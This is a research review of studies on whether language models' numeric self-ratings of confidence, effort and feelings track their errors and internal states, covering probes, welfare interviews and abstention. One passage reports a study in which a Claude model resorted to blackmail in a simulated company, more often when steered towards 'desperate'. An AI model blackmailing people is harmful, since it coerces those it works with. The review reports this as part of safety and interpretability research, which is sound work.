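| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.012 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.044 | 0.016 | 0.021 | 0.013 |
| Qwen 3 4B, reasoning | 0.032 | 0.039 | 0.032 | 0.033 |
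| Average of all 12 | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.014 |

Claude's self-esteem ratings had almost as much resolution as its confidence ratings, and GPT's goal ratings had over four times as much as its understanding ratings. Values this high are hard to reconcile with an AUROC below 0.65 on the same answers. Either the 0.65 limit applies within single domains, or the ratings don't rise steadily with accuracy. Differences between tasks can also raise the pooled figures, as they do for effort. Since the affective ratings add so little to confidence, the confidence rating must already contain most of their information about errors.

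Gemini's self-esteem ratings on the Standard set had a squared calibration error of 0.709, by far the highest in the study. That is a typical gap of 84 percentage points between the scaled rating and accuracy. A gap that large is possible only if nearly all the ratings were at the bottom of the range Gemini used and most of its answers were right. Gemini probably gave almost every question the same number, perhaps because it treated self-esteem as something that didn't apply to it. The scaling would turn even a steady, neutral 5 into a zero if Gemini never gave a lower rating.

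The researchers did not analyse the models' written descriptions of their feelings, so it is unknown whether the descriptions predict errors better than the numerical ratings do.

### Do models tell feeling and competence apart?

If a model gave high pleasantness ratings whenever it was confident, the two ratings would measure the same thing. Bhattacharyya and colleagues checked for this with exploratory factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying quantities, called factors, that could explain how ratings vary together. For each model, they compared the ratings with random data to decide how many factors to keep, and they allowed the factors to correlate.

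| What the ratings show | Models |
|---|---|
| Two factors, one for competence and one for affect | clearest in GPT 5.2 mini, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3.2, LLaMA 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 30B (instruction) |
| One factor, with effort running the opposite way to the rest | Qwen 3 30B (reasoning), GPT-OSS 20B |
| One factor, with effort running the same way as the rest | both versions of Qwen 3 4B, LLaMA 3.2 3B |

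The smallest models seem to give every question on the list a generally favourable or unfavourable number. On the Standard set, for example, the reasoning version of Qwen 3 4B gave ratings for pleasantness, self-esteem, goal, ability, understanding and confidence that all had a resolution between 0.040 and 0.050, while its effort ratings had a resolution of only 0.006. Its pleasantness ratings predicted errors about as well as its confidence ratings, probably because the two were much the same.

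Size doesn't fully explain which models clearly separated competence from affect, because the two versions of Qwen 3 30B are equally large and only the instruction version did.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that most models represent these concepts as psychological theory predicts. Their analysis supports a weaker conclusion, because it uses only the numbers the models wrote. A model trained on a great deal of writing about people will have learned that "able" goes with "confident" and "pleasant" with "good for my self-esteem". These associations could make its ratings consistent whether or not it has two internal states corresponding to the two groups of ratings.

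### Comparing ratings with a probe

Researchers can't check a rating of pleasantness against a known correct answer, but they can compare it with the model's internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) makes this comparison for four affective states: wellbeing (sad or happy), interest (bored or interested), focus (distracted or focused) and impulsivity (planning or impulsive).

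The researchers used eight open-weight models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the user. Sixty of the topics were everyday matters such as watercolour basics. The researchers wrote the other 40 to bring out a particular state, such as one about another rejected job application.

For each model and state, they trained a probe, which is a direction in the activations that they read as a measure of that state. To build the wellbeing probe, they had the model answer about 20 neutral questions twice, once under an instruction to adopt a sad tone and once under an instruction to adopt a happy one. They then took the difference between the average activations:

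$$v \;\propto\; \frac{\bar h_{\text{happy}}-\bar h_{\text{sad}}}{\text{variance within each tone}}, \qquad s = h\cdot v$$

Here h is the list of activations at one point in the text, a bar means an average over the answers, and v is the probe. Dividing each number in the list separately keeps a few wildly varying numbers from dominating the direction. The more the activations resemble those behind the happy answers, the higher the score s.

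After every reply, the researchers asked the model to rate a feeling from 0 to 9, such as how happy it was "right now", and to write only the number. They then removed the question and the rating so that neither would affect later turns. They used the average of the ten digits, weighted by their probabilities, instead of the digit the model wrote. In one conversation about moving house, LLaMA 3.1 8B wrote 5, and its weighted rating was 5.29.

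They also checked that the probes measured something relevant. First, they steered a model by adding the probe direction to its activations. Another language model compared the replies and picked the one steered towards "happy" (or the equivalent) 63% to 97% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Second, they told a model to respond in the happiest way possible, then deleted that instruction and read the probe on the reply. The score was higher than for a reply written under the opposite instruction. This held for all 32 combinations of model and state.

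### Before and after the question

Earlier comparisons of ratings with probes read the probe only after the rating question. Martorell and Bianchi read it at two points. The "before" score is the probe's average over the model's reply, before anyone asks about its state. The "after" score is taken as the model is about to write its rating.

| | Before the question | After the question |
|---|---|---|
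| Rise in rating for a one-unit rise in probe score, averages for the four states | 0.02 to 0.11 | 0.09 to 0.33 |
| Combinations with a significant positive link | 13 of 32 | 19 of 32 |
| Share of rating variance the probe explains in those combinations | 2.0% | 13.6% |

The first row is in standard deviations. The ratings were only weakly related to the probe score of the reply before the question, and considerably more strongly related to the score once the question was present. Both percentages overstate how closely the ratings track the probe scores, because they leave out every combination without a significant positive link.

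Between the first and tenth turns of the conversations, the average ratings for wellbeing, interest and focus rose, while the probe scores for the same states fell. The probe scores suggest that the models were growing less happy and less interested, the opposite of what a person would conclude from the ratings alone.

The "after" score comes from a single point at the start of a message rather than an average over a whole reply, which might have explained its stronger link with the rating. To test this, the researchers read the probe at the same kind of point after an ordinary user message. The link there was as weak as it was before the question.

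Asking for a rating also changed the probe score. The score after a rating question differed from the score after an ordinary message by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and even a question about the length of the last reply moved it just as much. Without a question, scores at the start of consecutive replies had a median correlation of 0.50. The score after an affective question had a correlation of only 0.12 with the score at the start of the ordinary next reply. The rating mostly tracks the changed score.

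This also matters for the seven-rating study, although the two studies share only one model, LLaMA 3.2 3B, and cover mostly different dimensions. In the seven-rating study, a model reads the rating questions before it begins the task, so that design has no "before".

### Does a happiness rating measure happiness?

Even the link after the question could be a coincidence of wording, so Martorell and Bianchi tested whether the models used the probed directions to produce their ratings. They steered each model towards one end or the other of a state while asking it to rate that state. The rating changed significantly in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations. Steering from one end to the other changed the rating by an average of 0.9 to 2.1 points, depending on the state, on a scale of ten digits.

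In two small LLaMA models, they also steered along 20 random directions. Four of the eight probes moved the rating more than every random direction did. We would expect fewer than one to do so if the probes were no better than random directions, so this is good evidence that the probes matter. But for the other four, at least one random direction had as large an effect.

The ratings were not specific to the state being rated. A rating was linked more strongly to its own probe than to any of the other three in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state, and picking a probe at random would give 8 on average. The wellbeing rating matched its own probe best in five of eight models, but ratings of the other states did so in only four of 24 combinations. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, the happiness rating had a coefficient of 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the happiness probe. The probes were not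 similar enough to one another to explain these mismatches.

The ratings were also not very specific to the model. The researchers asked the model how happy, interested, focused or impulsive the user seemed. These ratings were linked to the model's ratings of itself almost as strongly as its ratings of "the assistant" were, and for focus the link with the user was stronger. Much of what a model writes about its own mood may therefore describe the mood of the conversation.

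Larger models did better in some respects. The rating question changed their probe scores slightly less, and their ratings of themselves were more distinct from their ratings of the user. Their ratings of different states were also less alike, which agrees with the factor analysis, where the larger models separated the dimensions and the smallest merged them. But the larger models' ratings were not more specific to their own probes or more strongly linked to the probe score before the question. Clean factors therefore can't show that a model is reporting separate internal states, because models can learn to give different numbers to different questions without those numbers depending on the right states.

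The largest model tested has 27 billion parameters, and all eight ran in compressed form, gave their ratings without any reasoning and saw only one wording for each state. The newest models may behave differently, but that isn't a safe assumption, since the larger models tested were no better than the smaller ones on the measure that matters.

### Emotion concepts that change behaviour

The strongest evidence that large models have internal states resembling emotions comes from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*. According to *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026), Sofroniew's team found 171 internal representations of emotion concepts, such as curiosity, frustration and desperation, which tracked the emotional tone of a conversation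 and influenced what the model did. In a simulated company, the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. Strengthening "desperate" and suppressing "calm" raised this to 72%, and doing the opposite reduced it to 0%. The team calls these states functional emotions but does not claim that the model feels anything.

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think this name goes too far. They argue that emotions have two functions: interpreting a situation and reorganising how the mind deals with it. Fear, for example, narrows a person's attention and speeds up decisions, and these changes last for a while. They grant that Claude's representations serve some of the first function. But in people, they write, the same emotion produces different brain activity on different occasions, so a fear representation that always looks the same is more like knowledge of the word "fear". They also object that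 the representations don't serve the second function, because each step of the network's computation has a fixed structure and the representations only influence the next piece of text, as any other feature of the context does.

The second objection is weaker than it sounds. A language model's structure is fixed, but the weight it gives to each part of the text depends on what the text contains. Researchers could measure whether "desperate" narrows that weighting, but Goldenberg and Gross don't report a measurement. They say they would change their minds if they saw evidence of sustained changes in attention, processing speed and the likelihood of different responses, and they don't require a body or conscious feeling.

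For self-ratings, whether a model accurately reports a state matters more than what the state is called. The blackmail experiment shows that "desperate" affects behaviour, but not that the model would have rated itself as more desperate if asked. Martorell and Bianchi, citing Sofroniew and colleagues, say that emotion probes respond to the emotions of any character in a text, so a high reading for sadness may come from a sad user or from a sad character in a story the model is writing.

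### Self-ratings in welfare assessments

Anthropic also collects numeric self-reports when it assesses model welfare, meaning how well or badly things might be going for the model if it has experiences. It publishes the results in system cards, which describe how it tested a new model. For the June Anthropic *System Card* (2026), on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, another Claude model interviewed Mythos 5 about its circumstances. The interviews started from 41 questions on subjects such as consciousness and the retirement of old models, with about 40 interviews for each question. When a question touched on a possibly negative side of its situation, Mythos 5 rated its sentiment from 1 (highly negative) to 7 (highly positive), with 4 as neutral.

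Anthropic did the same for Claude Opus 5 in July. The most recent of the three assessments, in the September Anthropic *System Card* (2026), covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. To test how easily the ratings change, Anthropic also used interviewers that pushed for a positive or a negative answer.

| Model | Average self-rating (1 to 7) | Difference between positive and negative interviewers |
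|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 4.51 | 0.85 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.66 | 0.58 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 4.41 | 0.69 |

The averages differ by at most 0.25 points, while an interviewer's slant could move a rating by more than twice as much. With so many interviews, even a small difference in averages can be real, but it could come from a slight difference in how the models respond to the interviewer rather than in how they are doing.

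Anthropic compared Mythos 5's ratings with probes for 57 emotion concepts. The strongest correlations were 0.40 for "refreshed" and −0.37 for "exasperated". It read the probes on the turn in which the model gave its rating, which is the "after" position in Martorell and Bianchi's experiment. Squaring 0.40 gives 16%, close to their 13.6%, though the calculations differ slightly. The result fits theirs but doesn't show that the rating tracked a state that existed before the question.

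Differences in interview topic may also explain part of the correlation. An interview about deleting a model's weights will probably contain sadder language than one about the tasks it prefers, which could both lower the rating and raise the reading for sadness. Pooling interviews on different topics creates the same problem as pooling different tasks. Correlations among interviews that start with the same question would be much more informative.

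Anthropic is cautious about both measures. It warns that its probes respond to surface wording and context. It also says it would need to better understand how these states relate to self-reports before it could be confident that a model isn't suppressing anything. It trusts comparisons between models, and cases where independent tests agree, more than any single number. In September, Anthropic added that character, tone, awareness of being tested and welfare could affect the results, and that it can't yet separate them.

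In 93.9% of its responses, Mythos 5.1 itself wrote that it might be answering positively only because of its training, and in 89.8% that it lacked strong powers of introspection. These doubts are reasonable, but they are also self-reports. Anthropic suggests that the model may have picked them up from discussions of the subject in its training data, and doesn't attribute them to advanced self-awareness.

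Consistent answers reveal little about what these ratings measure. Mythos 5.1 took nearly the same position each time it discussed a topic, but either a stable inner state or a well-learned answer could produce that consistency. The consistency also has limits, since Mythos 5 sometimes expressed quite different opinions in long conversations that had pushed it away from its usual role as an assistant. In one simulated therapy session, it complained that Anthropic had never thanked it.

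The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) describes another danger of relying on self-reports and emotion representations in *Opus 4.7 Part 3*: a developer may end up improving the measures instead of the model's welfare. This could happen even in good faith, because a company that keeps adjusting its training until the ratings look healthy will get healthy ratings whether or not the model's welfare has improved. Anthropic partly answers this worry by saying that it doesn't directly train many of the views it tests, but it adds that its constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, may shape them.

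### Can a probe settle the matter?

Probes can also be wrong. Martorell and Bianchi trained theirs on replies that models were told to write in a sad or happy tone, and they concede that the probes may measure the feeling a text expresses, not a separate inner state. They argue that a self-report is still a poor measure if it doesn't match even the tone of the model's last reply. That is fair if the rating is supposed to describe the reply. But the model was asked how happy it was, and a person can write a cheerful message on a bad day. When the rating and the probe disagree, we can't tell from the experiment which of them is wrong.

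When they agree, there is a different problem, because the "after" score comes from the same step of computation that produces the rating. If the model has already computed an 8, the probe may be detecting the high number instead of a happy state. Part of the 13.6% could therefore come from comparing the rating with itself.

Another possible explanation for the shift of three standard deviations is that the model was about to write a single digit instead of a few friendly sentences. Anthropic notes that emotion probes at the start of a reply predict the emotional content of the text to come. This explanation would also explain why a question about length had the same effect as one about happiness. Martorell and Bianchi used the same template for all their questions, so they can't rule it out. Either way, the probe score after the question is a poor substitute for the score before it.

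The impulsivity probes separated test texts much better than the interest probes did, yet the interest ratings were more strongly linked to their probe. We would expect the opposite if faulty probes were hiding accurate self-reports, which makes that explanation less convincing.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest probing their own dimensions as a next step. For effort, a researcher could contrast easy and hard problems. Self-esteem and goals would be harder, because training a probe takes two sets of text that differ in the quality being probed, and someone would first have to decide what high self-esteem looks like in a language model.

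## Do ratings given before the answer help a model decide when not to answer?

A pre-task rating could let a model decline a question, or pass it to a person, without attempting it. But it rests on less information than a post-task rating, because the model can judge only whether it is likely to solve the question and has no answer to assess yet.

### What a model can estimate beforehand

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, state this difference formally and train models to give both ratings. If x is the question, z the model's reasoning and y its answer, the two ratings estimate different probabilities:

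$$\text{before: } P(\text{correct}\mid x) \qquad\qquad \text{after: } P(\text{correct}\mid x, z, y)$$

Even a perfect pre-task rating is limited in how well it can pick out errors, because it reflects the model's average chance of success over all the answers it might give to the question. Suppose a model attempts two questions ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second three times. The best possible pre-task ratings are 0.9 for every attempt at the first question and 0.3 for every attempt at the second. Over all 20 attempts, these ratings have an AUROC of 0.81, because they can't separate right from wrong attempts at the same question. Post-task ratings could in principle reach an AUROC of 1.

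Finlay and colleagues therefore trained the two ratings on different targets. The model is rewarded when its first rating is close to the share of its attempts that succeed, and when its second is close to 1 if this attempt is right or 0 if it is wrong. They trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems. On new problems of the same kind, the smaller model's second rating had a calibration error of 0.028, compared with 0.059 for the best method with only one rating. For the larger model, the errors were almost equal (0.022 compared with 0.023).

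The method with only a pre-task rating was the worst of the calibration methods at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.68 for the smaller model, compared with 0.75 to 0.79 for methods with only a post-task rating. For the larger model, it was 0.51, compared with 0.79 to 0.81. The larger model's result may understate how useful pre-task ratings can be, since its ratings hardly varied. Pre-task ratings easily collapse to a few values in this kind of training, and CALIBER has a separate warm-up stage to prevent that.

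The researchers also swapped the two targets, which made the second rating's calibration worse for both models on three unfamiliar sets of questions. On graduate-level science questions, for example, the larger model's error rose from 0.025 to 0.143. The change to the second rating's target probably caused the harm. If a model solves a question 60% of the time, a squared penalty trains it to write 0.6 before answering, whether the target is the average or each single result. But training the second rating on the average doesn't reward the model for checking the answer it has just written.

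Even with the right targets, the ratings changed only a little. On the unfamiliar questions, the smaller model's second rating was on average 5 points higher than its first for right answers and 3.6 points lower for wrong ones.

Without such training, seeing its own work can make a model's confidence less accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave ten models 499 software problems, each with a budget of 70 tool calls, and asked for a probability of success after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on the problems they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on the ones they failed. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Four of the ten models separated successes from failures significantly better at the end than after the first call, and models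 with a reasoning phase did no better than the others.

### Six versions of the same question

Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested whether pre-task ratings help a model choose when to abstain. They gave six models questions from the Hard set under six conditions:

- **Forced:** the model must answer, as in the main experiment.
- **Option only:** the model may write "ABSTAIN" instead of an answer, and gives no rating.
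- **Confidence, effort or ability:** in three separate conditions, the model first gives the named rating from 1 to 10, then answers or abstains.
- **All three:** the model gives all three ratings first.

For the effort question, the model rates how much effort it will need to solve the task correctly. This rating is a forecast, except perhaps for the reasoning version of Qwen 3 30B.

The table shows selective accuracy in percent.

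| Condition | GPT 5.2 mini | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3.0 Flash | Qwen 3 30B, reasoning | LLaMA 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced | 38.5 | 28.2 | 38.2 | 52.4 | 27.7 | 26.6 |
| Option only | 44.8 | 32.2 | 44.4 | 52.5 | 29.0 | 27.4 |
| Confidence | 45.6 | 35.2 | 45.7 | 52.8 | 29.0 | 27.8 |
| Effort | 45.7 | 39.4 | 46.9 | 53.0 | 29.4 | 27.0 |
| Ability | 43.5 | 37.4 | 46.2 | 52.8 | 29.3 | 27.7 |
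| All three | 45.8 | 41.5 | 53.4 | 53.2 | 29.3 | 29.3 |

Claude gained the most from rating its effort. Most of GPT's improvement came from the option to abstain, and ratings added at most one point. Gemini almost never abstained except on a set of 43 moral questions. It got 43% of one set of factual questions wrong when forced to answer, yet it declined fewer than 1% of them in every condition.

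Some of the figures for using all three ratings together look wrong. The study reports abstention and accuracy for each of the nine tasks. Weighting these results by the number of questions reproduces Claude's other figures to within 0.3 points, but gives about 37% for all three ratings instead of the reported 41.5%. For DeepSeek, it gives about 48% instead of 53.4%. LLaMA's figure and F1 score are identical to Qwen's, but LLaMA's task results imply a figure of about 27.7%. If the task results are right, Claude did best when it rated only its effort.

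The scores for the answered questions also seem to come from the forced condition. On a set of emotional questions where models rarely abstained, nearly every model's accuracy is the same to three decimal places in all conditions, which would be very unlikely if the researchers had scored new answers for each condition. Selective accuracy here therefore measures how well a model chose which questions to answer, not whether writing a rating first made its answers better or worse.

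### How good is the decision to abstain?

Bhattacharyya and colleagues treat abstention as a prediction that the model would have answered wrongly. Precision is the share of declined questions that the model got wrong when forced to answer. Recall is the share of all its forced errors that it avoided by declining. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

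With the effort rating, Claude declined about a third of the questions. It would have answered roughly 95% of those incorrectly, but they made up only 43% of all the questions it would have gotten wrong, which gives an F1 of 0.59. F1 was 0.49 with the confidence rating and 0.32 with only the option to decline.

F1 is a poor measure when most answers are wrong, because a model can raise its score just by abstaining more. If Claude had declined every question, its precision would have been 72% and its recall 100%, for an F1 of 0.84. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using abstention informedness, which is the share of wrong answers the model withholds minus the share of right answers it withholds. Perfect choices score 1, and declining everything or declining at random scores 0.

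Claude's informedness, calculated from the task results, was about 0.17 with only the option to abstain, 0.26 with confidence ratings added, 0.31 with ability ratings and 0.38 with effort ratings. The advantage of effort ratings therefore doesn't come only from more frequent abstention, but it could still come from declining whole kinds of task.

### Skipping hard tasks

Claude declined to answer 0.6% of mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam when it was only given the option to decline, and 67% when it rated its effort first. After rating its effort, it got 3.1% of the questions it answered right, compared with 4.1% of all the questions. It answered a third of the questions, but only about a quarter of the roughly 20 it could answer correctly. With so few right answers, the drop in accuracy could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the effort rating helped Claude identify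 the problems it could solve.

Declining these questions still raised Claude's overall accuracy, because it would have answered almost all of them incorrectly. Rating effort raised its selective accuracy from 28% to 39%. If Claude had declined the same share of questions in each task but chosen them at random, its selective accuracy would have been about 34%, so about half the gain comes from answering fewer questions on the hardest tasks.

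Most of the other half comes from a set of 500 obscure factual questions. Claude got 22% of them right when it had to answer every one. With the effort rating, it declined 61% and got 50% of the rest right. It selected very well, still answering about 98 of the 108 questions it could get right. But the option to decline, without any rating, already raised accuracy on this set to 44%, and adding the confidence rating didn't change that. Even without writing a number first, Claude could mostly tell which facts it didn't know.

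Someone who uses Claude only for advanced mathematics would therefore get far fewer answers and no better accuracy. An effort rating also doesn't always make a model more cautious. LLaMA declined 29% of the factual questions after rating its confidence but only 9% after rating its effort.

### Pre-task ratings as a ranking

A rating can be informative even if the model doesn't use it to decide whether to answer. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore sorted all the questions by pre-task rating, including those on which the model had abstained, and measured the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage. When the model gave all three ratings, they averaged them after reversing the effort rating.

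| Model | Confidence | Effort | Ability | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 mini | 0.591 | 0.575 | 0.542 | 0.616 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.517 | 0.490 | 0.494 | 0.509 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.574 | 0.569 | 0.573 | 0.620 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.663 | 0.719 | 0.648 | 0.707 |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning | 0.584 | 0.534 | 0.540 | 0.610 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 0.385 | 0.436 | 0.389 | 0.503 |

Effort ratings ranked the questions better than confidence ratings for only two of the six models, Gemini and LLaMA. These two also showed the largest lead for effort when models gave the ratings after answering. Averaged over all six models, the areas are nearly equal (0.554 for effort and 0.552 for confidence), so the usual advantage of effort ratings disappears when models give them before answering.

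The average of three ratings did best for four models. This may be partly because an average of three ten-point ratings can take many more values than one rating, so there are fewer ties. For Claude, confidence alone gave the best ranking, but effort led to the best decisions about when to abstain. The effort question may have changed how willing Claude was to decline without giving it better information about which questions to decline.

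By contrast, Gemini's effort ratings gave the best ranking in the table, but it answered almost everything. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the prompt called both answering and abstaining "valid responses" and set no penalty for errors. Without a penalty, a model should never abstain if the goal is to get as many right answers as possible.

### Do models act on their confidence?

Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts to solve programming tasks. Each contract paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. Before each decision, the model stated its probability of success. A model with probability p expects to earn p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, dollars by accepting, so it should accept when p is above 0.5 unless it is risk-averse. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half of them. A model that accepted every contract would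 therefore earn about nothing on average, and one that accepted only the tasks it could solve would earn about 50 cents per contract offered.

Every model was overconfident and kept predicting success more than half the time, even after seeing its own failures. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline more often, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half. It did not get better at telling which tasks it could solve, and its stated probabilities fell only somewhat. But its choices were already better than chance, so declining more often was enough to make a profit. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and earned about nothing.

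Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their stated probabilities, and that the poor results came from overconfidence. The test is fairly lenient because they estimated each model's attitude to risk from its decisions, but it does show that the decisions were related to the stated probabilities. They switched off hidden reasoning so that the probabilities would be real forecasts.

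A correlation like this could arise if both the rating and the decision depended on how hard the task looks. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tests this possibility in several steps. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 multiple-choice factual questions with no option to abstain. It then answered the same questions with a fifth option that let it decline. Its first-round confidence, calculated from token probabilities, was a far better predictor of which questions it declined than the questions' measured difficulty. A 10-point drop in confidence raised the chance of abstaining by about 12 points.

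But GPT-4o used this confidence inefficiently. It declined 57% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69%, up from 64% on all of them. Its token-based confidence separated right answers from wrong ones very well, with an AUROC of 0.90. If it had answered only the 43% of questions with the highest confidence, its accuracy should have been around 90%. The prompt may partly explain this, because it included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, though they all did.

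The researchers then steered Gemma 3 27B towards low or high confidence. Its abstention rate was 28.2% without steering, 66.5% at the low end and 7.0% at the high end. This shows that the steering direction controls abstention, but it is less clear whether it represents confidence. They built it by contrasting questions where the model strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining with questions where it preferred it only slightly. A direction that simply represented "answer rather than abstain" would have had the same effect.

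Stated confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models studied, even after the researchers controlled for token-based confidence and difficulty, though it predicted correctness less well than token-based confidence did. Here the model rated an answer it had already given, before it was offered the option to abstain, so the rating couldn't have been an excuse for declining. The four models are a favourable selection, though, because the researchers excluded Llama 3.1 70B for abstaining on only 4% of questions.

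### Delegating to a teammate

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, doesn't use ratings, on the grounds that a model can imitate how people talk about confidence. In the Delegate Game, a model can answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate, and the goal is to maximise the team's correct answers. The model first sees examples of the teammate's past answers, marked right or wrong. Ackerman had already tested which questions the model could answer alone, so a model that can predict its own errors should delegate the questions it got wrong in that test.

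Many of the 17 model versions did this to some degree, and newer ones did it more. After controlling for visible features of the question, such as its topic and length, the correlation between whether a model had earlier answered correctly and whether it chose to answer was never above 0.3. Correctness is a strict standard, since a model may be confident in a wrong answer. When Ackerman replaced correctness with a measure of how evenly the model's token probabilities had been spread over the options, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model.

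Visible signs of difficulty were often at least as influential, and they could mislead the models. Several models delegated questions that asked for a number, even though they were better than average at those. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 ever led its team to a higher score than either member's own, by 5.4 points on science questions and 8.6 points on factual ones.

Models can also have useful confidence and still answer too often or too rarely. In an earlier report on the game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too much, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated too little. The pattern was much the same when the models had no teammate and could only answer or pass, so misjudging the teammate's skill probably doesn't explain it.

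### Announcing what an error costs

If models are too willing or too reluctant to answer, a prompt could tell them how their responses will be scored. Zong and colleagues tell the model the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention, and ask for a confidence rating alongside the answer. When the model abstains, they then make it guess, which shows whether it withheld a right answer or a wrong one. The next table gives the results for GPT-5 mini on questions about little-known facts. The fourth column is the confidence above which answering earns more points on average than abstaining.

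| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Confidence needed | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | never answer | 78% | 68% |

Making the penalty for errors a hundred times as large changed almost nothing. Offering 40 points for abstaining had a large effect, but the model still gave many answers when it should have given none. GPT-5 mini seems to respond to a large reward for abstaining without calculating when an answer is worth the risk. Barkan and colleagues could not have noticed this, because success and failure were always worth one dollar in their contracts.

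The full I-CALM prompt also includes five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. With payoffs of +1, −1 and +0.4, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions and had an informedness of 0.44. Without the confidence rating, it answered only 25%, and informedness fell to 0.30. Here, asking for a rating made the model answer more questions and better at choosing which ones not to answer. Removing the payoffs lowered informedness to 0.33, and removing the principles lowered it to 0.38.

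### Leaving the decision to a program

A developer can let the model decide when not to answer, or have a program withhold every answer rated below a cutoff. Zong and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same questions, setting the cutoff so that the program released as many answers as the model gave with the I-CALM prompt.

| Model | Informedness, model decides | Informedness, program decides |
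|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.28 |

The researchers report that I-CALM improved informedness by 28.7%, averaging the percentage changes for the three models. Most of that average comes from Llama, the smallest model. For GPT-5 mini, a simple cutoff worked slightly better than I-CALM.

A cutoff would suit a model like Gemini 3.0 Flash, whose ratings are informative but don't guide its decisions about when to answer. It also makes pre-task ratings much less necessary, because a program can withhold an answer after the model has written it. The developer can then use a post-task rating, which is based on more information, and the only added cost is that of the discarded attempts. Pre-task ratings are more useful on tasks that take many steps or have effects outside the conversation, where an attempt may be too expensive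 or impossible to undo.

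## What inside the model produces the number?

When a model writes "confidence: 8", the 8 could come from an internal signal about its own answer, such as how easily it recalled a fact. If it does, researchers should be able to change the rating by changing that signal, without changing the question or the answer. The rating should also predict the model's errors better than another model could from the same text.

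The model could instead judge its work as an outside observer would, reporting low confidence in an answer about an obscure battle because such questions are hard for everyone. If so, another model of similar ability that sees the same question and answer should predict the first model's errors just as well.

The number could also come from how people usually talk about such tasks. If people mostly sound sure of the answers they write down, a model trained on their writing may default to a 9. Its ratings would then hardly differ between questions and would depend more on the wording of the request than on the answer.

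All three explanations could be partly true. A model has to compute its rating somewhere in the network even if it judges the answer as an outsider would, so finding an internal signal for confidence doesn't show that the signal contains information only that model has.

### A confidence signal just after the answer

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, looked for where in the text confidence first appears. They gave Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with its own earlier answers. A line break followed each answer, then instructions for rating confidence with one of several phrases, and then a colon, after which the model wrote its phrase.

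A language model passes every token through a stack of layers, and the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. The request for a rating therefore can't affect the activations at the line break before it. If those activations already contain a confidence level, the model computed it without being asked.

Steering at the line break changed the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon also changed it, but in later layers (30 to 35). Steering one token after the line break had no effect.

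The researchers also used activation patching, copying activations from one run of a model into another to see what information they carry. They replaced the activations of all the answer tokens with averages from other questions, and the model's confidence fell to the lowest level. Then they restored the original activations at a single token in a single layer. Restoring them at the line break brought back part of the original confidence, but restoring them at the next token brought back almost none.

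To test whether the line break merely contains a copy of the answer, the researchers also swapped its activations between questions. When activations from a low-confidence question replaced those from a high-confidence one, the confidence rating for the high-confidence question fell, even though the question and answer had not changed. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had much less effect. The line break therefore seems to hold a level of confidence that can be moved between questions.

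In a last test, the researchers used a shorter prompt with a scale from 0 to 9 and blocked the final colon from drawing on chosen parts of the text. Blocking access to the line break changed up to 21% of the ratings, while blocking access to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. The model thus seems to retrieve a stored confidence level instead of working one out when it writes the rating. But most ratings stayed the same even without access to the line break, and with the original, longer prompt, blocking it had no effect. The researchers suggest that the signal can also travel through the more than a hundred tokens of instructions between the line break and the colon, and they describe retrieval as the main route but not the only one.

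The line break played a similar role in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. In Magistral, however, disrupting the line break alone made no difference, apparently because the reasoning text also held the same information.

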